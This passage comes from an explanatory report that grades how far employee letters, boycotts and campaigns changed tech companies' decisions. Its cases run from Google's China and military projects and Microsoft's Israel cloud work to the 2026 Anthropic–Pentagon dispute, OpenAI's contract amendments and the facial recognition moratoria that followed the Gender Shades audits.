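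Six days later, The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reported that the company had moved groups of engineers off the project. The engineers had been using search queries from 265.com, a Beijing-based website, to work out which results they would have to block. A complaint from Google's own privacy team, which nobody had told about this, stopped them, and Google shut off the data. TechNode's *Google’s secret China project “effectively ended” after internal confrontation* (2018) described the data as critical to the project.

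In July 2019 a Google vice president, Karan Bhatia, told the Senate that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly. A spokesperson then said Google had "no plans" to launch search in China but didn't rule out doing so later, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated*. The outcome is a 3. The evidence is moderate for staff pressure as a whole and weaker for the petition alone, because Congress and human rights groups were pressing Google at the same time. A few people with a formal role in approving projects probably had more influence than the hundreds who signed the petition.

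Google employees won their fastest victory over the company's new advisory council on AI ethics. Google announced the council's eight outside members in late March 2019, including Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April, employees called for her removal in an open letter that described her views as "anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). The letter had about 2,500 signatures within days. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned.

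Google then abolished the whole council, little more than a week after announcing it. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Google said the council couldn't function "in the current environment". This met the signatories' demand to remove James, but probably few of them wanted the council abolished, since they had objected to only one adviser. It was also about as easy a concession as a company can make, because the council had done no work yet. The evidence that the letter caused the decision is only moderate, because Google never named it as the cause and also faced criticism from outside the company.

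### Border agencies and army headsets

In June 2018, while the US government was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border, over 100 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the company was not contributing to family separations and was supporting email, calendar and document systems. That may have been accurate, but it did not address the employees' objection to helping the agency at all, and the contract continued.

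Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, to stop hosting Palantir, which supplied software to ICE, and to stop selling face recognition to the police. About 450 had signed by October. Amazon kept Palantir as a customer. At Salesforce, a business software company, more than 650 employees asked for a review of a contract with Customs and Border Protection. Salesforce kept the contract but set up an office for the ethical use of its technology. A spokesperson told Maldonado that conversations with employees had led to the office, so the evidence for this outcome, which scores a 1, is strong.

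Microsoft employees petitioned the company again in February 2019, over a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens, a headset that overlays images on the wearer's view, for American soldiers. They wrote that they had not signed up to develop weapons, and asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop all weapons work and set up an independent ethics board. Nadella refused within days, and in 2021 the army agreed to a production deal worth up to $22 billion for 120,000 headsets.

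Microsoft handed the programme over to the arms company Anduril in 2025, after years of technical trouble. Although this resembled what the letter had demanded, there is no sign that the letter had anything to do with it.

### Should staff decide defence policy?

Nadella defended the HoloLens contract by saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies to protect citizens' freedom. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said in 2018 that the people who defend the United States should have "the nation's best technology". Microsoft also offered to let employees who objected move to other projects. Bezos said that the country would be "in trouble" if large technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department.

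This argument has some merit. Voters can remove a government but not Google's engineers, and a few thousand well-paid employees in California and Washington State are not representative of the public. If their objections decided what the army could buy, unelected people would have considerable power over national defence.

But the Maven petitioners wanted their employer to turn down some of its business, not to decide what the Pentagon did. Companies turn down business all the time, and the Pentagon remained free to hire someone else, as it did. The argument also depends on voters and legislators knowing what the government is buying. Google's part in Maven was hidden behind a subcontract, and Kraus notes that the programme's budget is classified and that the programme has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years.

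The managers' case is stronger if it is limited to the claim that a company that has agreed to supply a democratic government shouldn't pull out whenever its staff dislike a policy. That is a reason to settle the limits before signing, which is also when staff have the best chance of changing them. It has little bearing on sales to other countries' armed forces.

### The letter for Timnit Gebru

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation because she had set conditions for staying. About 2,700 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders signed a letter asking the company to explain how it had handled the paper and to commit to research integrity and academic freedom.

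Pichai told staff that he had heard the reaction and was sorry that the episode had led some of them to question their place at Google. He promised a review. In February 2021 Google announced new procedures for sensitive departures and tied some executives' performance reviews to diversity goals. That same month it fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential data. Google did not give the public account that the signatories wanted or bring Gebru back. A score of 1 seems right, though it is generous and rests on the new procedures.

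### Two campaigns over cloud services for Israel

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. That October about 90 Google and 300 Amazon employees published an anonymous letter in the Guardian calling on their companies to pull out. The campaign grew after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. On 16 April 2024 protesters held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, including one in the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud division.

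Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and, according to the organisers, about 50 in all. The company said they had disrupted colleagues' work, and that Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Pichai told staff that Google was a business, not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics, and the contract continued.

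In 2024 a group of current and former Microsoft employees called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service) began asking the company to end all its work for the Israeli military. Microsoft dismissed several of them for protests, including two who disrupted its fiftieth anniversary celebrations in April 2025. In May 2025 the company said reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

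On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered a new review nine days later. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, continued.

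The journalism was clearly the main cause. More than a year of staff protest had led to dismissals and a denial, but Microsoft partly withdrew within seven weeks of a single Guardian investigation. Smith also thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which he said had drawn on information Microsoft couldn't see because of its customers' privacy.

The evidence that the protests influenced Microsoft is weaker. Protesters kept attention on the subject, and Smith knew about them because they occupied his office in August. But he didn't credit them, and Microsoft dismissed several of those who took part. Employees may have mattered more as sources than as protesters. The Guardian relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and on people inside the company, and without these sources there might have been no investigation.

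Differences between the two contracts also help explain the results. Microsoft could point to a specific breach of its terms of service and switch off a few services for one unit, while the Nimbus protesters wanted Google to abandon a whole national contract. Google may not have been free to do that. In 2021 a lawyer for Israel's finance ministry said the contract's terms barred the companies from shutting down services in response to a boycott.

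Microsoft's decision is also hard to reconcile with Nadella's defence of the HoloLens deal, which relied on the US government being elected. Israel's government was elected too, and Microsoft still barred its military from some uses of Azure.

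## What did letters and boycotts change in the 2026 dispute over military AI?

In the disputes of 2018 to 2025, employees opposed military work that their managers wanted. In early 2026, the managers of Anthropic, a frontier AI company, refused the military's terms, and employees of rival companies signed a letter in support. The US government then imposed a punishment on Anthropic that no company in the earlier disputes had faced.

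### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human oversight, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans.

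On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable" but that the department had "many other vendors to choose from", none of which had raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

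Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Her ruling did not require the department to keep using Claude, and a government lawyer said the department would finish phasing out Anthropic's products by 30 September, as reported in Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

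Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the company's exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the exclusion remains in force in the meantime. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

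### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic was facing Hegseth's deadline, the department was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of both companies published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" by continuing to refuse to let the department use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

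The letter began with nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google, according to The Decoder. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported that by 28 February it had 93 from OpenAI and 573 from Google, all confirmed as current employees, though some kept their names off the public list. The total later reached almost a thousand. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking Google to adopt Anthropic's two limits for its Gemini model.

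The signatories wrote that the department was trying to split the companies by making each one fear that its rival would agree first. They added that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. This fairly described Hegseth's argument to Amodei. A company that refuses alone loses the contract, and a rival does the work anyway. If several companies know the others will also refuse, the department's threat to go elsewhere is much weaker.

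The plan had two weaknesses. The letter expressed employees' views, but executives sign the contracts. It also covered only two of Anthropic's rivals, Google and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to put its model, Grok, on the department's classified systems, so the department would have had a supplier even if both had refused.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, initially seemed to side with the signatories. He told staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic but that he still wanted a Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He got one on 27 February, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic.

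### How OpenAI's contract changed

OpenAI said it had kept its red lines, and published some of the contract's wording on 28 February. Critics soon found gaps in the wording. The contract restricted the handling of "private information", but American agencies can lawfully buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that using AI to analyse purchased data could amount to mass surveillance.

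On 2 March OpenAI announced additional terms. The table compares the two versions, using the wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Terms after 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with existing law |
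| Data bought from brokers | No mention | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans with it |
| Military intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | No exclusion | No use without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of them where law or policy requires a human | No change |

The change to the rules on purchased data was substantive, and Anthropic had reportedly sought similar protection in its own negotiations. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new surveillance wording "a significant improvement" but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

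The weapons clause prohibits only what existing rules forbid. OpenAI argued that its models couldn't power fully autonomous weapons anyway, because such weapons would need a model on the device and it was supplying its models only through the cloud. A drone that has lost contact with its base may need an onboard model, but it is less obvious that one with a working data link would.

The surveillance terms also have a weak point in the word "intentionally", which a former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) was a "get out of jail free card" because the department could say any surveillance was accidental. Brad Carson, another former official, doubted that the contract really excluded the intelligence agencies, because they would need such tools for urgent work like the war in Iran.

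Outsiders can't settle these doubts because OpenAI and the department have not published the whole contract. A freedom of information lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of documents on the military's AI deals, many of them heavily redacted. One version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely turn down a military request. OpenAI said that this version was a draft and that the company had rejected the wording. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then hours later said to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI also says the signed agreement contains its red lines.

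OpenAI has a reasonable argument that protection depends on more than wording. It kept control of its own safety filters and planned to involve staff with security clearances in the work. Anthropic had relied on its terms of use, and Judge Lin's order records that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. A strict promise that nobody can check may protect people less than a looser one backed by filters, if the filters work and OpenAI is willing to use them against a major customer.

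### Did criticism cause the amendment?

There is strong evidence that criticism led OpenAI to seek the new terms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman himself approached the department to rework the contract, and that the change followed "widespread backlash". He publicly explained the surveillance wording by saying that "there was so much focus on this". He also admitted to staff that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

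It is harder to tell whose criticism mattered most. Many OpenAI employees had signed the open letter, and Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at the company, wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal "was worth it". Fortune (2026) judged that some of OpenAI's social media posts that weekend seemed aimed at calming its own staff. Altman first announced the new terms in an internal post. These details suggest employees had at least as much influence as customers, though customers were more visible.

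A campaign called QuitGPT was urging people to abandon ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Euronews (2026) reported on 2 March that the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million participants. That figure included anyone who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or signed up on the campaign's website. The campaign's counter seems to have passed 1.2 million before OpenAI signed the Pentagon deal, so the total was not purely a response to it.

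In an interview published as *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers later claimed 4.5 million participants and estimated that they had caused more than 200,000 cancellations. Nobody outside the campaign has confirmed either number. ChatGPT had over 900 million users at the time, so 200,000 would be about 0.02% of them, although paying subscribers matter more to OpenAI than the average user.

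The best independent figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from 27 to 28 February. One-star reviews rose 775% that day. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls averaged about three times their level over the previous 30 days. Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

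These percentages are large, but Lee doesn't say how many people deleted the app, and deleting it doesn't cancel a subscription. ChatGPT's daily American users fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level. Its daily users worldwide rose 3% on the Monday, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. The boycott probably didn't seriously damage OpenAI's business, but Altman couldn't know on 2 March whether the losses would continue.

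### Google's classified deal

In April, while Google was still negotiating over classified work, more than 560 employees signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse it. The signatories included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. The employees wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

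The April signatories asked for more than the February signatories, who had wanted two limits. They wanted Google to turn down all classified work, because employees might never learn of harmful uses on a secret network. This demand dealt with the problem that had made OpenAI's new terms so hard to check, but Google could not meet the demand and still have a deal.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) confirms that Google agreed to put its AI on classified military networks, as OpenAI and xAI had. Google had given in to protests over Project Maven in 2018, but it dropped its pledge against weapons work in 2025, so the new agreement did not break that pledge. The Intercept had not obtained Google's classified contract by September, so it is unclear whether the contract includes the limits that Google's staff had requested from Dean.

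### Grading the demands

| Demand | Made by | Outcome | Evidence that pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and OpenAI refuse the department's terms together | Signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" | 0 | None needed |
| Keep OpenAI's models out of domestic surveillance | The same signatories and other critics | 2 | Strong |
| Keep OpenAI's models out of weapons that kill without human oversight | The same signatories | 0 | None needed |
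| Let independent lawyers read OpenAI's full contract | OpenAI staff and outside analysts | 0 | None needed |
| Show transparency and restraint over military work | Protesters at OpenAI's offices | 2 | Weak |
| Adopt Anthropic's two limits at Google | Over 100 Google AI staff | Unknown | None |
| Refuse all classified military work | Over 560 Google staff | 0 | None needed |

The surveillance demand scores a 2 because the new wording still depends on the department's intentions. The weapons demand scores a 0 because the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract was already in the first version and nobody managed to strengthen it. The protesters' demand also scores a 2, for the same concession as the surveillance demand. It was vague enough that almost any amendment would have met part of it.

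The letters and boycotts did not help Anthropic much. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms, but the government kept the designation. Anthropic's only relief came from Judge Lin.

### Why the companies responded differently

Staff, customers and the government all put pressure on these companies, but the government could do the most damage. Luders's cost theory can be adapted to include it. A company should refuse a government contract at its critics' request only if

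p × D > V + q × B

where p × D is the expected damage from the critics, V is the value of the contract to the company, q is the chance that the government will punish a refusal, and B is the cost of that punishment. Before February 2026 an executive could reasonably have set q close to zero. After Anthropic's designation, nobody could.

Even without the threat of punishment, OpenAI's critics may not have had enough leverage to stop the deal. The agreement OpenAI expanded was worth up to $200 million over two years. If 200,000 subscribers really did cancel, and each had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost about $96 million over the same period. This comparison is rough, because the agreement might have paid less than the maximum and losing researchers could have cost far more. But the boycott would have had to grow much larger to outweigh both the contract and the risk of being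 blacklisted.

The surveillance amendment required a much smaller sacrifice from OpenAI. The department accepted it within days, and one of its officials told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". OpenAI could therefore satisfy some of its critics without losing the contract or angering the government. This fits the prediction that strong pressure to make a large sacrifice leads to a half-measure.

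Anthropic is harder to fit into the theory because it refused despite having the most to lose. It told the department that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", so its leaders apparently saw giving way as very damaging. Customers responded to the refusal with a surge in downloads, though Amodei couldn't have counted on that. Conviction is probably the best explanation, as it was for William Craig in Northern Ireland.

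Google faced weaker pressure than OpenAI. Its staff objected, but its customers don't seem to have organised a boycott on the scale of QuitGPT. Google was also still negotiating in April, after seeing Anthropic punished and OpenAI take the worst of the criticism for signing.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the other companies could have "closed ranks" with Anthropic but let the administration play them off against one another. He is right that a joint refusal would have been harder to punish, since the department could hardly have blacklisted every leading American AI company. But each company would have had to trust its rivals not to sign first. Almost a thousand employees could tell one another that they wanted the companies to act together, but they could not commit their employers to doing so.

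## Did public pressure change facial recognition products?

Rival AI companies could not maintain a common position against the Pentagon in 2026, but in 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all stepped back from selling facial recognition to American police within four days of one another. Campaigners had demanded this for two years, and they had unusually good evidence because researchers had measured several companies' products before and after publicly criticising them.

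### The Gender Shades audit

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, became interested in the subject when face-tracking software for an art installation didn't work reliably on people with darker skin. She then tried commercial programs on photographs of herself. Some couldn't find a face, and the rest consistently got her gender wrong, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

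*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, labeled faces as male or female. (Timnit Gebru's departure from Google prompted a petition in 2020.) The researchers chose this task because a label is easy to mark right or wrong.

Existing collections of test photographs were about 80% to 86% lighter-skinned, so a product could score well on them while doing badly on everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers counted the three darkest as "darker". They ran the test in April and May 2017 and found these error rates:

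| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's product was right about 94% of the time overall, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Poor photographs don't explain the gap. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru also analyzed the South African portraits separately, where picture quality was high and skin types varied. The products still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men.

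### Did naming the companies improve their products?

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. In August 2018, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019, *Actionable Auditing*).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
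|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, still had about the same error rates as the named companies had in 2017.

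A weakness of this comparison is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much they improved. The named companies cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. If Amazon had improved as much without being named, its error rate in 2017 would have been between 49% and 62%, which is no better than chance. It therefore seems unlikely that every company was improving at the same pace anyway.

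This still isn't an experiment, which would have tested all five companies at the start and chosen at random which to name. Buolamwini and Gebru instead picked large companies with public demonstrations of their products, which may fix problems faster whether or not they are named. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit, so Kairos had felt some of the pressure too. Five companies is also a very small sample.

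IBM may have begun work on its new model months before it received the results of Buolamwini's audit. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on the model for eight or nine months and that it wasn't "specifically a response to her paper". But Puri also said the company had taken up Buolamwini's questions directly, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions.

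*Gender Shades* called for companies to close the gaps between groups. Microsoft nearly did, while IBM's product still made errors on one in six darker-skinned women. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for that group in its own version of the test, but it counted only the answers its software was most confident about. The outcome is a 2 overall. The evidence is moderate, but better than in most cases with that grade because there is at least a comparison group.

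The improvement was also narrow, since guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying a suspect. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on matching one photograph to another, and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Improving accuracy can also create new problems. To make its training data more diverse, IBM collected photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

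### Amazon's two years of refusal

Many campaigners wanted police not to have facial recognition at all, even if it became more accurate. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon had been selling its product, Rekognition, to police departments. The ACLU and more than forty other groups wrote to the company that month, according to Privacy SOS's *Amazon should follow Google’s lead and stop selling face surveillance tech*. The coalition later grew to nearly 100 groups, and it asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to any government agency.

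Amazon replied in June. Matt Wood, who ran AI at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), wrote that nobody had reported police abusing Rekognition, and pointed to benefits such as preventing human trafficking, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon responds to call to stop marketing facial recognition to police*.

In July the ACLU ran a test designed to get legislators' attention. It used Rekognition to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the required confidence level too low (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). The objection was technically fair, but the ACLU had used the default setting, and a police department could have done the same.

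By then the campaign's supporters included civil rights and religious organisations, hundreds of thousands of petition signatories and some of Amazon's shareholders, according to Privacy SOS. The Amazon employees who petitioned Jeff Bezos that summer wrote that they "refuse to contribute to tools that violate human rights", as quoted in Newsweek's *Amazon Staff Demand Jeff Bezos Stop Selling Face-Scanning Tech to Police*. In 2019 a group of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, defended Raji and Buolamwini's findings against Amazon's criticism and asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to the police.

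Public pressure had not changed Amazon's position by February 2020, when Andy Jassy, the head of AWS, was still defending police use of Rekognition, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*.

### June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police violence spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress about police reform. He named Floyd in the opening and announced that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (IBM, 2020).

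Amazon followed on 10 June with a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology. In a two-paragraph statement, Amazon said Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge" of regulation, and that a year might give Congress enough time. The statement did not mention the protests or the campaign.

The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition technology to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (quoted in Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

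The companies gave up little business by making these promises. IBM reportedly had little invested in the technology, according to Route Fifty's *IBM bows out of facial recognition market* (2020). Smith said Microsoft wasn't supplying it to any American police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Amazon had the most to give up, but SiliconANGLE (2020) named police customers in only two states, Florida and Oregon.

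The protests clearly changed Amazon's mind that month. By the end of 2019 the company had heard and rejected every argument against selling to police, but it gave way 16 days after Floyd's death. The campaign had done little new in the meantime, apart from shareholder votes on Rekognition and other surveillance products on 27 May. Even Kade Crockford of the ACLU's Massachusetts branch gave the protests much of the credit, writing that Amazon and Microsoft had "continued with business as usual" until the movement that followed the murder. This account is fairly convincing because a campaigner might be expected to credit the campaign.

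But most of the protesters weren't asking for changes to software. Companies could respond to them by giving money to charity or issuing a statement about racism, and many did. The ACLU and its allies had spent two years turning facial recognition into a police reform issue, so Amazon had a specific concession it could make when it needed one. Buolamwini's work was part of that effort. Kamala Harris, one of the senators Krishna wrote to, had already cited *Gender Shades* in letters to federal agencies.

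IBM's move probably mattered too. Mutale Nkonde, an AI policy adviser, argued that its letter to legislators who were considering a police reform bill "put Amazon in political danger" (quoted in *The two-year fight to stop Amazon from selling face recognition*, Berkman Klein Center, 2020). Anthropic was in the opposite position in 2026, when it angered the government by holding back.

Amazon's moratorium scores a 2 because the coalition had asked for an end to sales to all government agencies. There is moderate evidence that the campaign helped cause it. Microsoft also scores a 2, but the evidence is weak because the company had no police customers to drop and had already turned down a request from a California police department. IBM is harder to grade because the coalition hadn't written to it.

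### What became of the promises

Amazon narrowed its promise almost immediately. The announcement covered "police use" of the technology. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of Amazon's terms for *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* and found that by 26 June 2020 the ban applied only to criminal investigations. This gives some support to the scepticism in *Amazon's Facial Recognition "Moratorium" Is a Public Relations Stunt* (2020), by the digital rights group Fight for the Future.

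In May 2021 Amazon extended its one-year moratorium indefinitely without explaining why. A week earlier, several groups had launched a campaign called "Eyes on Amazon" to demand a permanent ban, as Common Dreams (2021) reported. The timing is only weak evidence that the campaign influenced Amazon, because the company had to decide before 10 June anyway, and Congress had not passed the rules Amazon said it was waiting for.

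AWS's service terms, last updated in May 2026, still apply the moratorium to police departments that use Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations. Searches for missing persons are exempt, and it is doubtful whether federal agencies count as police departments. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition to search images for things like weapons and nudity. The disclosure didn't mention facial recognition, and Amazon told Computer Weekly that it was "false" to suggest the company had relaxed the moratorium. The FBI declined to say which features it could use.

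Microsoft has kept its promise. According to Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?*, customers must agree not to let the service be used "by or for" an American police department. The company has also retired the gender labels that Buolamwini and Gebru tested, along with software for guessing emotions. In May 2024, according to Biometric Update, it tightened the rules for its Azure OpenAI service to bar police anywhere in the world from using it for real-time facial recognition on body or dashboard cameras to identify people in public.

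IBM's 2020 letter promised only to stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition. In 2023 journalists revealed that the company had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics system for the British government, including facial matching for immigration and police work. IBM said the contract was consistent with the letter because the system wasn't general purpose and wouldn't carry out mass surveillance. People who had understood the letter to mean that IBM was leaving facial recognition entirely had reason to feel misled.

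### Other suppliers and city bans

The three decisions probably didn't reduce police use of facial recognition much, because police departments bought most of it from specialist companies such as NEC and Idemia, which kept selling it. The exact effect can't be measured because the United States has no national count of police face searches.

Clearview AI, which lets police search billions of photographs copied from the internet, grew quickly. It said in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its software in the past year. In March 2023 its chief executive said American police had run nearly a million searches. These are the company's own figures, but they show that police departments could easily find a supplier. They don't show that Clearview's customers came from Amazon, which may have had very few police customers.

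A letter like the one to Amazon would have been unlikely to sway Clearview, because Clearview depended on police sales, while they were a negligible part of Amazon's business. The ACLU instead sued Clearview under an Illinois biometric privacy law. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses in the country. It also agreed to stop selling to police in Illinois for five years, though it could still sell to police elsewhere.

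Bans on police use apply whichever company makes the software, so police can't get around them by switching suppliers. San Francisco passed the first in an American city in May 2019, while Amazon was still refusing to stop selling the technology to police. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that year, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, in 2020. The ACLU had been running a national campaign for local control of police surveillance, and its branches pushed for the bans in several of these cities. The bans score a 3, with moderate evidence.

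City councils can also reverse their bans. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, then in July 2022 allowed it again for investigations of violent crime, so its result is rated 3 (partly reversed). A city's ban also doesn't bind neighboring police forces. In 2024, journalists found that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run face searches for them at least five times since the city's ban.

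## How have letters and staff pressure changed OpenAI's governance?

Campaigns at OpenAI have mostly been about who controls the company, whereas the facial recognition campaigns were about a product. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary and had a duty to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity.

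Between 2023 and 2026, staff, former staff and outside groups made at least six serious attempts to change who controls OpenAI or how its leaders behave.

| Episode | Main demand | Outcome | Evidence that pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, November 2023 | Bring back Sam Altman and replace the board | 3 | Moderate |
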